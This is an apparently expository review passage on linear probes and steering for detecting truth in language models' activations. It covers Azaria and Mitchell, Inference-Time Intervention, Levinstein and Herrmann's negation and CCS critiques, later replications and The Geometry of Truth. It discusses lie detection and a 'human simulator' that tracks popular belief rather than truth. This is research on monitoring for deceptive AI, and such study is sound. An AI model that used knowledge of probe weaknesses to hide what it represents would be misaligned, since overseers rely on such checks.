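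| Average | | | 71.0 | 83.0 |

Holding out a topic rules out some simple explanations, since a classifier that had only learned facts about cities would not work on inventions. The same network trained on the activations of BERT, an older language model, averaged 54.3 per cent accuracy, so the wording of the statements does not seem to reveal which ones are true. When Azaria and Mitchell shuffled the labels at random, the classifier reached only 62.5 per cent on its training data, compared with 86.4 per cent with the real labels. They conclude that it was finding real structure in the activations, although a network of this size might well memorise random labels if trained for more than five passes through the data.

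When asked directly, OPT-6.7b was never more than 52 per cent accurate without examples, and averaged about 54 per cent with three or five labelled examples from the same topic. Comparing the probability of each statement after "It is true that" and after "It is false that" gave 55.9 per cent accuracy. The gap between this and the classifier's 71 per cent may reflect knowledge that the model fails to express, but because the model's answers were close to chance, it may instead have been unable to follow the instruction. The same doubt applied to GPT-J's answers in the study by Liu and colleagues.

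### What "lying" means in the title

Lying means asserting something one believes to be false, but OPT-6.7b and Llama-2-7b made no assertions in the main experiment. They processed sentences that Azaria and Mitchell had assembled from tables, and the classifier learned to predict whether those sentences were true. The experiment measures how much information about truth a classifier can extract from a model's activations while the model processes a sentence. In the body of their paper, Azaria and Mitchell put "know" and "believes" in quotation marks and say only that a model "might" know when a statement it has just generated is false.

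A second experiment used statements the model had written. Azaria and Mitchell gave OPT-6.7b a true statement, let it continue with the most likely token at each step, and kept 245 factual claims. Three judges rated 48.6 per cent of these claims true. Classifiers trained on all six topics labelled between 56 and 64 per cent of them correctly, depending on the layer. The classifiers called about 70 per cent of the statements true, so the usual cut-off of 0.5 was too low. When Azaria and Mitchell used 30 per cent of the statements to choose a better cut-off, accuracy on the rest rose to between 65 and 71 per cent. The AUROC, which doesn't depend on the cut-off, was between 0.66 and 0.76. Layer 28 now gave the best results instead of layer 20, and Azaria and Mitchell could not explain why.

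Even this experiment involves errors more than lies. Azaria and Mitchell describe a model that begins a sentence with "Tiztoutine has a population of" and then has to guess, because the figure was not in its training data. They wanted to run the classifier alongside a model so that the system could mark or delete sentences that were probably false, which is a more modest aim than detecting deception.

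### Steering a model along the truth direction

A classifier can find information that does not affect what the model writes. Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, tested whether a truth direction affects the output by pushing activations along it while the model was answering. They describe their work as following CCS in eliciting latent knowledge directly from activations. They also note that it was unclear whether the CCS direction was causal or only correlated with the model's processing of truth.

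Li and colleagues used TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions designed to attract common misconceptions. Each question has several true and false answers, which gave them 5,918 question-answer pairs. For each pair, they recorded the outputs of LLaMA-7B's attention heads at the last token. An attention head is a component that adds information from earlier tokens to the vector for the current one. LLaMA-7B has 32 heads in each of its 32 layers, and each head produces a vector of 128 numbers. They trained one linear probe per head. Many probes did no better than chance, but the best, on a head in layer 14, was 83.3 per cent accurate on pairs not used in training. Always choosing "false" would be right about 56 per cent of the time, because false answers outnumber true ones.

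The intervention changes only the heads whose probes are most accurate. At every token the model generates, each chosen head's output becomes

new output = old output + α × σ × θ

Here θ is the truth direction for that head, scaled to length 1; σ is the standard deviation of the head's activations along θ; and α sets the strength of the change. In the main experiment, Li and colleagues changed 48 heads with α = 15, moving each head's activations 15 standard deviations in the "true" direction.

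The paper compares several ways of choosing θ, each at its best strength. The truthfulness score is the share of answers that are true. A model can raise this score by answering "I have no comment" to everything, so the main score multiplies it by the share of informative answers. In the multiple-choice version of the test, the model has to give a true answer a higher probability than the false ones.

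| Direction | Truthful (%) | Truthful × informative (%) | Multiple choice (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 31.6 | 30.5 | 25.7 |
| Random | 32.3 | 31.2 | 25.8 |
| CCS | 34.7 | 33.4 | 26.2 |
| Weights of the linear probe | 36.3 | 34.8 | 27.0 |
| Difference in means | 45.1 | 42.3 | 28.8 |

The CCS direction worked barely better than a random one, even though Li and colleagues used labels to decide which end of it represented true answers. The difference-in-means direction, which runs from the average activation of false answers to that of true ones, worked best by a wide margin. The linear probe's direction separates the training answers better because it was trained to separate them, but it had less effect on what the model wrote.

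On Alpaca, a version of LLaMA trained to follow instructions, the combined score doubled from 32.5 to 65.1 per cent. On Vicuna, another such version, truthfulness rose from 55.6 to 88.6 per cent, but the share of informative answers fell from about 93 to 84 per cent. When each method could use 5 per cent of the questions, putting worked examples in LLaMA-7B's prompt gave a higher combined score than the intervention, 49.5 per cent against 43.5, and using both gave 51.4.

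These results are good evidence that the direction affects the model's answers, but weaker evidence that it represents truth. Li and colleagues say that TruthfulQA covers one aspect of truth, avoiding common human misconceptions, so a direction learned from it may mainly steer a model away from popular myths. Multiple-choice accuracy improved much less than written answers, which suggests that the intervention changed the kind of answer the model writes more than its ranking of true and false ones. Some of the effect does carry over to other questions, since the same directions, without any adjustment, raised LLaMA-7B's accuracy by 4.7 points on Natural Questions, 1.5 on TriviaQA and about 4.5 on MMLU. Li and colleagues do not claim that the method comes close to ensuring truthful answers.

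### Adding the word "not"

Almost all the statements in Azaria and Mitchell's dataset are affirmative. A classifier that detects truth should also work on negated statements. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), both philosophers, tested this in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*. They chose negation because theories of rational belief assign probabilities to a statement and its negation together. They name ELK as one of the research programmes that a working lie detector would help.

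They first rebuilt the classifier for LLaMA-30B, a model with 60 layers, using layers 52, 56 and 60. They trained ten classifiers for each topic and layer and reported the best. On Azaria and Mitchell's own kind of test it worked about as well as before, with accuracies in layer 56 ranging from 72.8 per cent on animals to 88.2 per cent on cities. (An extra set about capital cities reached 97.3 per cent, but it overlaps heavily with the cities in the training data.)

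Then they negated statements from two topics, scientific facts and companies, turning "The earth orbits the sun" into "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". About half of the negated statements were true. They trained one group of classifiers only on affirmative statements from the other topics. They trained a second group on those statements plus the affirmative versions of the test statements and negated statements from the other negated topic. For example, the classifiers in this group that were tested on negated scientific facts had been trained on 550 negated statements about companies.

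| Test set and training | Layer 52 (%) | Layer 56 (%) | Layer 60 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific facts, affirmative | 81.0 | 82.1 | 82.6 |
| Scientific facts, negated; affirmative training only | 37.3 | 37.3 | 40.8 |
| Scientific facts, negated; some negated training | 60.1 | 56.8 | 52.6 |
| Companies, affirmative | 74.2 | 76.6 | 72.2 |
| Companies, negated; affirmative training only | 43.1 | 46.0 | 55.5 |
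| Companies, negated; some negated training | 59.6 | 62.9 | 56.7 |

Five of the six classifiers trained only on affirmative statements did worse than guessing on negated statements. A classifier that ignored the word "not" would give each negated fact the same answer as the original, so it would be wrong wherever it had been right. At layer 56, its accuracy would fall from 82.1 per cent on the affirmative facts to about 18 per cent on the negated ones. The measured accuracy was 37.3 per cent, between that and the 50 per cent expected from guessing, so the classifiers seem to have responded partly to the content of a sentence regardless of whether the sentence affirmed or denied it. Levinstein and Herrmann conclude that the classifiers probably learned some feature that correlates with truth in the training statements but not in statements that differ even slightly from them.

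The extra training helped less than one might expect, although it could also mislead a classifier. One that had memorised "The earth orbits the sun" as true would tend to label its negation true as well.

Azaria and Mitchell's paper includes two false negated sentences in a short list of further examples. Their classifier correctly gave both low scores, 0.03 for "Humans don't need water" and 0.08 for "Jennifer Aniston is not an actress". It also gave "Kevin Durant is a basketeer" 0.05, though they count that sentence as true, so its answers depended on word choice.

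The negation test is a fair objection to these classifiers, since they did well on affirmative statements using the same model and layers. It is less conclusive about what LLaMA-30B represents, because Levinstein and Herrmann looked only at the last part of the model. They expected truth to be processed there, after grammar and meaning, but Azaria and Mitchell got their best results halfway or five-eighths of the way through. One reader commenting on *Still no Lie Detector for LLMs*, the short version of the paper, advised using intermediate layers because late ones are more concerned with individual tokens. Another reported that the best probe for Llama-3.3-70B was in layer 22 of 80. Later researchers repeated the negation test with cleaner datasets, and some attributed the failure to a second direction that depends on whether a statement is negated.

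### A low loss with chance accuracy

Levinstein and Herrmann also trained CCS on LLaMA-30B. Their contrast pairs were plain sentences and their negations, such as "The earth is flat" and "The earth is not flat". These pairs are more like the examples Burns and colleagues used to introduce the method than the long film reviews they tested it on.

CCS solved the problem it was given almost perfectly. Linear probes reached losses between 0.002 and 0.004, far below the 0.20 of a constant probe. Their accuracy was between 53 and 56 per cent, barely above the scoring rule's minimum of 50. A non-linear probe with one hidden layer of 100 units did no better:

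| Layer | CCS loss | Accuracy (%) | Average output, affirmative | Average output, negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 52 | 0.013 | 50.2 | 0.389 | 0.601 |
| 56 | 0.003 | 56.8 | 0.990 | 0.012 |
| 60 | 0.009 | 55.2 | 0.968 | 0.035 |

In layers 56 and 60, the non-linear probes had learned to recognise negation. They gave nearly every affirmative sentence a probability close to 1 and nearly every negated one a probability close to 0. These outputs satisfy both parts of the CCS loss regardless of which sentences are true.

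Levinstein and Herrmann normalised the activations for affirmative and negated sentences separately, as Burns and colleagues had done, by subtracting each group's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. This should have prevented a probe from telling the two groups apart. A linear probe's weighted sum then has the same average in both groups, so it cannot score every sentence in one group above every sentence in the other. But a non-linear probe can use other differences. Suppose one number in the vector is −1 or 1 equally often for affirmative sentences, and for negated sentences it is 0 half the time and otherwise −1.41 or 1.41 equally often. Both groups have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, but a non-linear probe can separate them completely by checking whether the number is close to −1 or 1.

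The paper had at first described the failure of normalisation as general. In the *Philosophical Studies* version (2024), Levinstein and Herrmann credit Daniel Filan with pointing out that the linear probes could not separate the two groups. That correction makes the linear result more troubling for CCS, whose probes are normally linear, because here they reached a very low loss without tracking either negation or truth. A researcher without labels sees only the loss, and could not tell from it that the probes had failed.

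The experiment is limited evidence against CCS in general, for two reasons. Levinstein and Herrmann did not report CCS results for LLaMA-30B on the original question-and-answer datasets, so the failure could come from the model, the layers or the sentences. Working out what is true helps a model more with a question followed by "Yes" or "No" than with a bare statement. LLaMA-30B's vectors also contain 6,656 numbers each, so with only hundreds of pairs, a linear probe can separate them in many arbitrary ways with almost no loss. Burns and colleagues had a similar ratio of numbers to pairs and often found truth anyway, which suggests that truth stood out more in their data.

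### Properties that coincide with truth

Levinstein and Herrmann do not think that better experiments would remove the difficulty, and they give a separate argument for each way of training a probe. The one about labelled data runs as follows:

1. A supervised probe learns to predict labels, so people must label its training statements correctly.
2. People can do this only for statements that are clear and settled. They have to leave out "We are morally responsible for our choices" or "If the minimum wage is raised to $15 an hour, unemployment will increase".
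3. Among clear and settled statements, many other properties coincide with truth or nearly so. The true ones are also easy to verify, commonly believed, acceptable to say in company and accepted by scientists.
4. A probe that detects one of these properties scores as well, in training and in testing, as a probe that detects truth.
5. Researchers can add statements that separate truth from some of the rivals, but they cannot remove every rival without including statements that they are unable to label.
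6. The purpose of the probe is to judge statements whose truth people do not know, and there the properties can come apart.

Mistaken labels make the problem worse. The scientific facts include "Humans have five senses", which is common in textbooks but not clearly true. On such an item, a probe for what is commonly believed scores better than a probe for truth. This is a small example of the human simulator from the 2021 report.

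Steps 1 to 5 are hard to dispute. They show that a good score cannot distinguish a truth probe from its rivals, but they do not show that training will produce one of the rivals. Whether it does depends on which properties the model represents and which are easiest to find. A model may have a prominent truth direction and no equally convenient direction for "true and easily verified online". Levinstein and Herrmann accept that a probe might find truth naturally if the model represents it clearly enough, and they call this a highly empirical question. They take the negation results as a reason for pessimism.

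Contrast-consistent search needs no labels, so the argument above does not touch it. Their second argument uses a rule that holds for every proposition A:

Pr(A) + Pr(not A) = 1

CCS relies on A being the statement x itself, but A can also be "x is true and commonly believed". Its negation is "x is false or not commonly believed", and the two probabilities still add up to one. Any other property could replace common belief. A probe can therefore be perfectly consistent and confident while tracking something other than truth. Each pair of numbers in the table gives a probe's output for the statement and then for its negation.

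| Statement | Truth | Believed by most people | True and commonly believed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Earth orbits the Sun | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| The Sahara is the largest desert on Earth | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| The largest desert on Earth is in Antarctica | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |

Every pair in the table has a CCS loss of zero, but the three probes agree only on the first statement. Of the two alternatives to truth, "believed by most people" is more plausible because the same test works on a statement and its negation wherever most people hold one view or the other. To produce the last column, a probe has to detect "true and commonly believed" in the affirmative text and "false or not commonly believed" in the negated one. If it tested both texts for "true and commonly believed", it would give 0 to the Antarctic sentence, because few people believe it, and 0 to its negation, because that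 is false, resulting in a loss of 1.

Requiring a probe to obey the other laws of probability would eliminate some rivals to truth, but Levinstein and Herrmann argue that this would still fall far short of singling out truth. They expect the clustering methods that Burns and colleagues tried alongside CCS to have most of the same problems, with some changes.

### Whose probabilities they are

A probe that is always right might still not show what the model believes. Levinstein and Herrmann imagine someone who forecasts share prices using only the advice of an uncle who is always wrong. The forecaster reverses whatever the uncle says and gets every price right, so the forecasts depend entirely on the uncle's views but are the opposite of them. Training a probe on true labels works the same way, because it rewards the probe for being right about the world, whether or not the model believes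 the same thing.

They borrow three conditions from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding for when a pattern of activations represents a property. The pattern must carry information about the property, the model must use the pattern in its task, and it must be possible for the pattern to be wrong. The uncle's nephew has the information, but the uncle does not use the nephew's forecasts when he buys shares. Probe accuracy is evidence only for the first condition. The steering experiments of Li and colleagues give some evidence for the second, because moving activations along the direction changed the answers. However, the effect of a large artificial change does not establish that the model relies on the direction when nobody interferes.

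CCS outputs also don't measure how strongly a model believes a statement, because a probe can lower its loss by moving its outputs toward 0 and 1, however uncertain the model may be. A probe that gives a statement 0.6 and its negation 0.4 has a loss of 0.16. If it changes these to 0.99 and 0.01, the loss falls to 0.0001. At best, CCS could show which of the two statements the model accepts.

All of this assumes that language models have beliefs. Emily Bender and colleagues, who called such models "stochastic parrots", and the AI researcher Murray Shanahan had argued that they do not, because they only predict which words follow which. Levinstein and Herrmann reply that this confuses a goal with the means to it. An investor may care only about profit and still need accurate beliefs about companies to make it. In the same way, keeping track of what is true may be a good way to predict text.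 Shanahan also requires that a believer be able to update its beliefs in response to evidence from the world. Levinstein and Herrmann argue that this does not count against language models, which change during training and can take in new information from a prompt.

They do not conclude that models have beliefs, and they consider whether a given model has them largely an empirical question. Biologists and philosophers have described conditions in which evolution does not favour accurate beliefs, or even having beliefs at all, and training might resemble those conditions. Goldstein and Levinstein later answered a related challenge, that memorisation and shallow shortcuts fully explain what language models do.

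One experiment Levinstein and Herrmann propose would test degrees of belief. A prompt describes an urn with six yellow balls and four purple ones, from which someone draws a ball at random. The statement "The ball drawn is purple" has a known probability of 0.4, and a probe that reads the model's degree of belief should return about that number. Researchers could generate any number of such statements without having to find facts that the model is likely to know.

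### Statements the model wrote itself

*Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues, 2025) repeated Azaria and Mitchell's experiments on the same two models. Averaged over 20 classifiers, accuracy at the best layer was 71.1 per cent for OPT-6.7b and 82.8 per cent for Llama-2-7b, almost exactly the original figures.

Servedio and colleagues questioned the dataset instead. Swapping in a random entry from a table produces sentences such as "The zebra uses flying for locomotion", which models are unlikely to write. The dataset also includes facts that may not have been in a model's training data, and a model cannot classify a statement as true or false without information about it.

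Their first remedy was to make the false statements more plausible. They measured each candidate sentence's perplexity, which is low if the model gives the sentence's tokens high probabilities. They kept a fact only if the true sentence's perplexity was in the lowest tenth of the candidates, which they took as a sign that the model knew the fact. They drew the false version from candidates with perplexity at most slightly higher than the true sentence's. For example, the old dataset gave tantalum the symbol Cs, while the new one for Llama-2-7b gave it Tm.

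Classifiers trained on the old statements were less accurate on the new ones, but stayed above chance. For Llama-2-7b at layer 16, average accuracy over the five table-based topics fell from 83.2 to 74.5 per cent. Accuracy on cities hardly changed, at 89.4 per cent, while accuracy on animals fell from 78.8 to 58.4 per cent. Some of the original accuracy on animals therefore came from absurd false statements. The remaining accuracy supports Azaria and Mitchell, because the classifier could still often identify the true sentences in the new dataset even though they were no longer more probable than the false ones.

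The second dataset consisted of sentences the models wrote. Servedio and colleagues asked each model questions from TriviaQA, a collection of quiz questions, ten times each and had GPT-4o mini check the answers against the known ones. They kept the questions a model got right about half the time. Llama-2-7b, for instance, wrote both "Guinevere was married to Arthur" and "Lancelot was married to Guinevere". The questions came from 14 quiz websites, and the researchers trained each classifier on sentences from 13 of them and tested it on sentences from the remaining one.

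Average accuracy was between 55 and 60 per cent in every layer of both models. Choosing a better cut-off did not help, and neither did training on Azaria and Mitchell's original statements. Answers to questions from SQuAD 2.0 and TruthfulQA gave similar results. Servedio and colleagues conclude that these classifiers are not adequate for checking a model's own statements in practice.

It is less clear whether the models held knowledge that the classifiers missed. Servedio and colleagues assume that a model which answers correctly half the time knows the fact and sometimes hallucinates. But it may equally be guessing between two names it associates with the question, in which case its activations would contain little for a classifier to detect. GPT-4o mini's marking will also have introduced some wrong labels. The two models tested were small and already old in 2025, and Servedio and colleagues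 acknowledge that larger ones might do better.

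## The Geometry of Truth

Levinstein and Herrmann's negation test did not settle whether the fault lay with the probes, the statements, the layers or the model. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2024) took up the question with cleaner statements. They released the paper in October 2023 with experiments on LLaMA-13B, then rewrote it in August 2024 around LLaMA-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion weights. They argue that large enough models represent the truth of simple factual statements along a direction. On their account, a probe trained only on affirmative statements can miss that direction because another feature coincides with truth in those statements.

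### Simple statements and their negations

Marks and Tegmark wanted to know how a model represents statements it understands, and had no interest in how many difficult facts it knows. They found Azaria and Mitchell's statements confusing for this purpose and wrote new ones from templates:

| Dataset | Statements | Template |
|---|---|---|
| Cities | 1,496 | The city of [city] is in [country] |
| Negated cities | 1,496 | The city of [city] is not in [country] |
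| Spanish words | 354 | The Spanish word "[word]" means "[English word]" |
| Negated Spanish words | 354 | The Spanish word "[word]" does not mean "[English word]" |
| Larger than | 1,980 | [Number] is larger than [number] |
| Smaller than | 1,980 | [Number] is smaller than [number] |
| City conjunctions | 1,500 | It is the case both that [statement] and that [statement] |
| City disjunctions | 1,500 | It is the case either that [statement] or that [statement] |

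Much of the work went into removing clues other than truth. Each city has more than 500,000 people and a name no other city on the list shares. The false statements about cities name each country as often as the true ones do, so a sentence ending in "China" is no more likely to be true than any other. Marks, who speaks Spanish, manually deleted the words with more than one good translation. Each half of a conjunction is true with probability 0.71, so that about half of the conjunctions are true.

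"The Geometry of Truth" uses "truth" to mean only whether a declarative sentence is factually correct. This excludes whether an answer to a question is right, whether someone sincerely holds an opinion such as "I like that plan", and whether a model follows an instruction to answer wrongly. For harder tests, Marks and Tegmark borrowed three messier datasets, including Azaria and Mitchell's statements about companies.

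### Truth and probability

Language models are trained mainly to predict text, so a supposed truth probe might only detect how probable a sentence is. In most collections, true statements also tend to be more probable. The correlation between a statement's truth and the log probability that LLaMA-2-70B gives it is .85 for the cities and .95 for the Spanish words.

Adding "not" reverses the correlation between truth and probability. After "The city of Paris is not in", LLaMA-2-70B assigns the highest probability to France, which makes the sentence false. The correlation is −.63 for the negated cities and −.89 for the negated Spanish words. A probe that detected probability would therefore do well on the affirmative statements and worse than guessing on the negated ones, which is the pattern Levinstein and Herrmann had found.

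Marks and Tegmark also built a control set, called "likely", from text that is neither true nor false. They had LLaMA-13B write up to 100 tokens, then ended the passage with either the most probable next token or the 100th most probable. One passage, a programmer's request for help, ends improbably with "I have installed python 3.7 together". A probe trained on 10,000 such passages can learn about probability but not truth. If it classified true and false statements as well as the other probes did, there would be little reason to think those probes had found truth.

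### Finding the right token

Before training any probes, Marks and Tegmark looked for the activations that matter when a model judges a statement. They gave it a prompt with two labelled examples, such as "The city of Tokyo is in Japan. This statement is: TRUE", followed by "The city of Chicago is in Canada. This statement is:". They then ran the same prompt with "Toronto" instead of "Chicago", which makes the last statement true, and saved all the activations. Next they used activation patching: they reran the Chicago prompt, each time replacing one vector, for one token in one layer, with its counterpart from the Toronto prompt. If a replacement makes "TRUE" much more probable relative to "FALSE", the vector carries information that the model uses.

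Three groups of vectors had a large effect in LLaMA-2-13B. Those at the city's name probably represent the city, and those at the end of the prompt already hold the model's answer. The third group is at the last word of the statement and the full stop after it, where the model has seen the whole statement but has not yet reached the request for a verdict. Marks and Tegmark took their activations from this group, using the full stop in layer 15 for LLaMA-2-13B. In the 70B model, the full stop had this role for statements about cities but not for those about Spanish words, so using it suits the largest model less well.

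### Opposed and orthogonal axes

With the location settled, Marks and Tegmark plotted each dataset along its top two principal components, the two directions in which its activations vary most. In LLaMA-2-13B and 70B, the true and false statements of the curated datasets form separate clouds, although principal component analysis uses no labels. The separation appears in the early-middle layers. According to their online guide to the plots, true and false conjunctions in the original LLaMA-13B separate four layers later than the statements they join, perhaps because the model has to evaluate the parts before the whole.

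The patterns in the plots come partly from the datasets, whose statements differ in little except truth. In Azaria and Mitchell's company statements, the top two components mostly show which of three templates a sentence came from. Even in the clean data, the plots show features other than truth. The plot for "larger than" also shows how far apart the two numbers are, and some conjunctions form a small cluster because both of their cities are in the same country.

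Plotting two datasets together shows whether they share a truth direction, and often they do not. For "larger than" and "smaller than" statements, LLaMA-2-7B groups them by surface features such as the presence of the word "eighty". In the 13B model, true and false statements separate within each dataset, but the two truth directions are opposite. In the 70B model, they separate along a common direction. A similar change occurs across the layers of LLaMA-2-13B for statements about cities and their negations, whose truth directions are opposed in early layers, perpendicular around layer 12, and aligned in later layers.

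Marks and Tegmark suggest that a second feature causes this. For cities it might be close association, which is high for "Beijing" with "China" whether or not the sentence contains "not". A simple version has two numbers per statement, one for truth and one for association:

| | Cities | Negated cities |
|---|---|---|
| True | (1, 1) | (1, −1) |
| False | (−1, −1) | (−1, 1) |

The axis from false to true is (2, 2) for the cities and (2, −2) for their negations, so the two axes are at right angles. If the model represents association three times as strongly, the axes become (2, 6) and (2, −6), which are nearly opposed at about 143 degrees apart. If it instead represents truth three times as strongly, they become (6, 2) and (6, −2), about 37 degrees apart. If truth gradually strengthened relative to association, all three stages would appear.

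It would also explain below-chance accuracy on negated statements. A probe trained on affirmative cities in the association-heavy case learns the direction (1, 3). It gives a true negated statement, at (1, −3), a score of −8 and a false one, at (−1, 3), a score of 8. It therefore misclassifies every negated statement.

This explanation only partly fits Levinstein and Herrmann's results. They found the failure in the last layers of LLaMA-30B, but in LLaMA-2-13B the axes are already aligned in the later layers. The company statements and scientific facts they negated were also more varied than sentences about cities. Marks and Tegmark say that many of their first results also seemed to hold for LLaMA-30B, but they did not rerun the earlier test on it.

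### Difference in means against logistic regression

Li and colleagues had found that the difference-in-means direction steered LLaMA-7B better than the direction from a trained linear probe. Marks and Tegmark explain why this might happen. The method, which they call mass-mean probing, needs no optimisation:

θ = mean activation of true statements − mean activation of false statements

p(x) = sigmoid(θ·x)

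Logistic regression finds the direction that best separates the labelled statements, which may not be the direction in which the model represents truth. The two directions differ when the model represents another feature in a direction that is not perpendicular to the truth direction.

Suppose activations have two dimensions, with truth along (1, 0) and an unrelated feature, such as the length of a name, along (1, 1), 45 degrees away. Each activation vector is t × (1, 0) + f × (1, 1). Here t is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and f takes the values −2, 0 and 2 equally often in each group.

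| Value of f | True statement | False statement |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | (−1, −2) | (−3, −2) |
| 0 | (1, 0) | (−1, 0) |
| 2 | (3, 2) | (1, 2) |

The mean is (1, 0) for the true statements and (−1, 0) for the false ones, because the values of f average to zero. The difference between the means, (2, 0), points exactly along the truth direction. It classifies these statements poorly because it uses only the first coordinate, which f also changes. With a cut-off at zero, it misclassifies the true statement at (−1, −2) and the false one at (1, 2), leaving four out of six correct.

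Logistic regression learns the direction (1, −1) instead. Subtracting the second coordinate from the first gives 1 for every true statement and −1 for every false one, so the probe classifies all six correctly. But this direction is 45 degrees from the truth direction, because it is tilted to cancel the effect of f. Moving activations along it therefore changes f as well. For example, adding (1, −1) to the false statement at (−1, 0) gives (0, −1), which corresponds to t = 1 and f = −1.

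For statements of the same kind as the training data, Marks and Tegmark correct the difference-in-means probe:

p(x) = sigmoid(θ·Σ⁻¹x)

Here Σ is the covariance matrix, which describes how the activations vary within each group, true and false. The correction tilts the probe away from features like f and, in this example, back towards (1, −1). If both groups follow normal distributions with the same covariance, the corrected probe and logistic regression find the same direction. The correction therefore improves classification within one collection, but the raw difference may be the better choice for steering and for new collections.

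### From numbers to Spanish

In the first version of the paper, Marks and Tegmark trained probes on layer 12 of LLaMA-13B and tested them on datasets with different topics and sentence forms. Probes trained only on number comparisons were more than 95 per cent accurate on statements about the meanings of Spanish words, whichever training method was used. "Seventy-four is larger than sixty-one" and "The Spanish word 'gato' means 'cat'" share almost no vocabulary, so word recognition is very unlikely to explain this accuracy.

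Probes trained on the control set of likely and unlikely text did clearly better than chance on the affirmative cities dataset, where true sentences are more probable. They generally did poorly on other datasets, especially those with negated statements or number comparisons. In the "larger than" dataset, for example, LLaMA-13B assigns a higher probability to the false "Eighty-one is larger than eighty-two" than to the true "Eighty-one is larger than sixty-four". These results are good evidence that the model's activations carry information about truth beyond how probable the text is.

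Marks and Tegmark also trained probes on cities and their negations together. In the table of truth and association above, this removes the confounding feature, because the average true statement across both datasets is at (1, 0) and the average false one is at (−1, 0). Probes trained this way on LLaMA-13B averaged 73 per cent across the tests with logistic regression, 84 with CCS and 86 with difference in means. For LLaMA-2, they conclude that difference in means generalises about as well as other methods, a more modest claim than in the first version, where it led.

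Levinstein and Herrmann's CCS probes did barely better than guessing on plain sentences paired with their negations. Cities and their negations are pairs of the same kind, so the CCS result on them shows that such pairs do not by themselves prevent the method from finding truth. CCS can work with simple, uniform sentences and a layer nearer the middle of the model.

Even when a direction transfers to other datasets, a probe still needs a threshold to separate true statements from false ones. Many of the training sets did not determine a threshold that would work on other datasets, and Marks and Tegmark left this problem to later work. Later researchers tested generalisation more widely and got less uniform results.

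### Making a model treat false statements as true

The third line of evidence comes from changing the model's activations. Marks and Tegmark gave the model several Spanish words with meanings labelled TRUE or FALSE, then an unlabelled statement such as "The Spanish word 'uno' means 'floor'." They added a probe's direction to the activations at the statement's last word and full stop, and measured whether the model favoured TRUE. They subtracted the direction to make a true statement look false. They scaled each direction so that adding it once would shift the probe's output for the average false statement to its output for the average true one.

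The revised paper reports the normalised indirect effect (NIE), which expresses the change as a share of the natural gap between true and false statements. Let d be the probability of TRUE minus the probability of FALSE, averaged over a group of statements. Then, for an attempt to make false statements look true,

NIE = (d for false statements after the change − d for false statements before it) / (d for true statements − d for false statements, both before the change)

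An NIE of 0 means the change had no effect, and an NIE of 1 means the model labels false statements TRUE as confidently as it does true ones. In the first version's experiments on LLaMA-13B, d was −0.45 for false statements and 0.55 for true ones, a gap of 1.00. A change that raised d for false statements to 0.32 would have covered 0.77 of that gap, giving an NIE of .77. For attempts to make the model label true statements FALSE, true and false swap places in the formula.

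These are the revised paper's figures for LLaMA-2-13B:

| Training data | Direction | False to true | True to false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | Logistic regression | .13 | .19 |
| Cities | Difference in means | .77 | .90 |
| Likely and unlikely text | Difference in means | .70 | .54 |

The first two rows support the argument about logistic regression. Both probes were trained on the same sentences about cities, yet one direction shifted the model's answers about Spanish words four to six times as far as the other. In an experiment in the first version, applying the change to other statements in the prompt had no effect on the final answer, so the direction does not simply make the model more likely to output TRUE wherever it is added.

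The last row is awkward because nothing in the control set is true or false, yet its direction made false Spanish statements look true almost as effectively as the direction from the cities did. It was less effective at making true statements look false, but still had a considerable effect. The first version called the control set's effect "small and inconsistent", but even there, at the best strength for each, its difference-in-means direction raised d for false statements to 0.23, compared with 0.25 for the direction from the cities.

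The choice of test may partly explain this. In LLaMA-2-70B, truth and probability correlate at .95 on affirmative Spanish statements, so pushing a statement towards "probable" should have much the same effect as pushing it towards "true". Negated Spanish statements, where the correlation is −.89, would separate the two better. The evidence that the probes found more than probability comes mainly from the transfer tests.

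The first version also needed large interventions. It multiplied each direction by the factor that worked best, which ranged from 4 to 15 for difference in means on the city datasets and from 14 to 47 for logistic regression. The most effective intervention took LLaMA-13B from labelling true statements TRUE with 77 per cent probability to labelling them FALSE with 89 per cent probability. It was nine times as large as the probe's estimate of the distance between true and false statements, so the probe's direction is very unlikely to have matched the model's exactly.

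### Why the difference in means steers well

EleutherAI offered a mathematical explanation in a post about these results. In its setup, a later part of the model reads a concept off the activations with a linear rule, β·x + a, and the researcher does not know β. The proof assumes only that this rule would predict the researcher's true-false labels better than the best constant guess. It follows that β·θ is positive, where θ is the difference in means. Otherwise, the rule's average score for true statements would be no higher than for false ones, and a constant guess would do at least as well under any of the usual losses.

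Moving along θ therefore always changes the unknown rule's output in the right direction. For any other direction, some permitted rule's output would change the wrong way. In the two-dimensional example, the model might use β = (1, 2). Adding the difference in means, (2, 0), raises that rule's output by 2, while adding the logistic regression direction, (1, −1), lowers it by 1.

The guarantee is of limited use for finding out what a model believes because, as EleutherAI points out, it also holds when the model relies on a different concept that correlates with truth, or when the labels reflect human misconceptions. For example, a model might track what people commonly believe. On a dataset of well-known facts, common belief would predict the labels far better than a constant guess, and the difference in means would steer the model successfully. Successful steering therefore shows that the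 direction overlaps with something the model uses, but not that this something is truth.

In a related theorem, EleutherAI had proved that neutralising the direction between the means of two groups erases all the information a linear classifier could use to tell them apart, however many features distinguish them. Burns based his suggestion that there is only one truth-like feature on Roger's removal of the direction between the true and false means, but the theorem implies that Roger's result does not show that there is only one.

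### What kind of truth

Marks and Tegmark claim that, at sufficient scale, language models linearly represent the truth or falsehood of factual statements. Their evidence on scale comes from a few sizes of one model family. They use only simple, uncontroversial statements, so they do not try to distinguish truth from what is widely believed or what educated people believe. In the paper's first version, they listed this as a limitation and, citing Levinstein and Herrmann, said their probes might be detecting properties such as "commonly believed" or "verifiable".

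The negated statements rule out the explanation that a probe tracks probability instead of truth, because the two diverge in those statements. They don't rule out common belief, which matches truth in all the curated datasets. Most people with a view on the matter would agree both that Paris is in France and that Paris is not in Japan. The human simulator from the 2021 eliciting latent knowledge problem would therefore label every curated dataset correctly.

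### How a truth direction could arise in training

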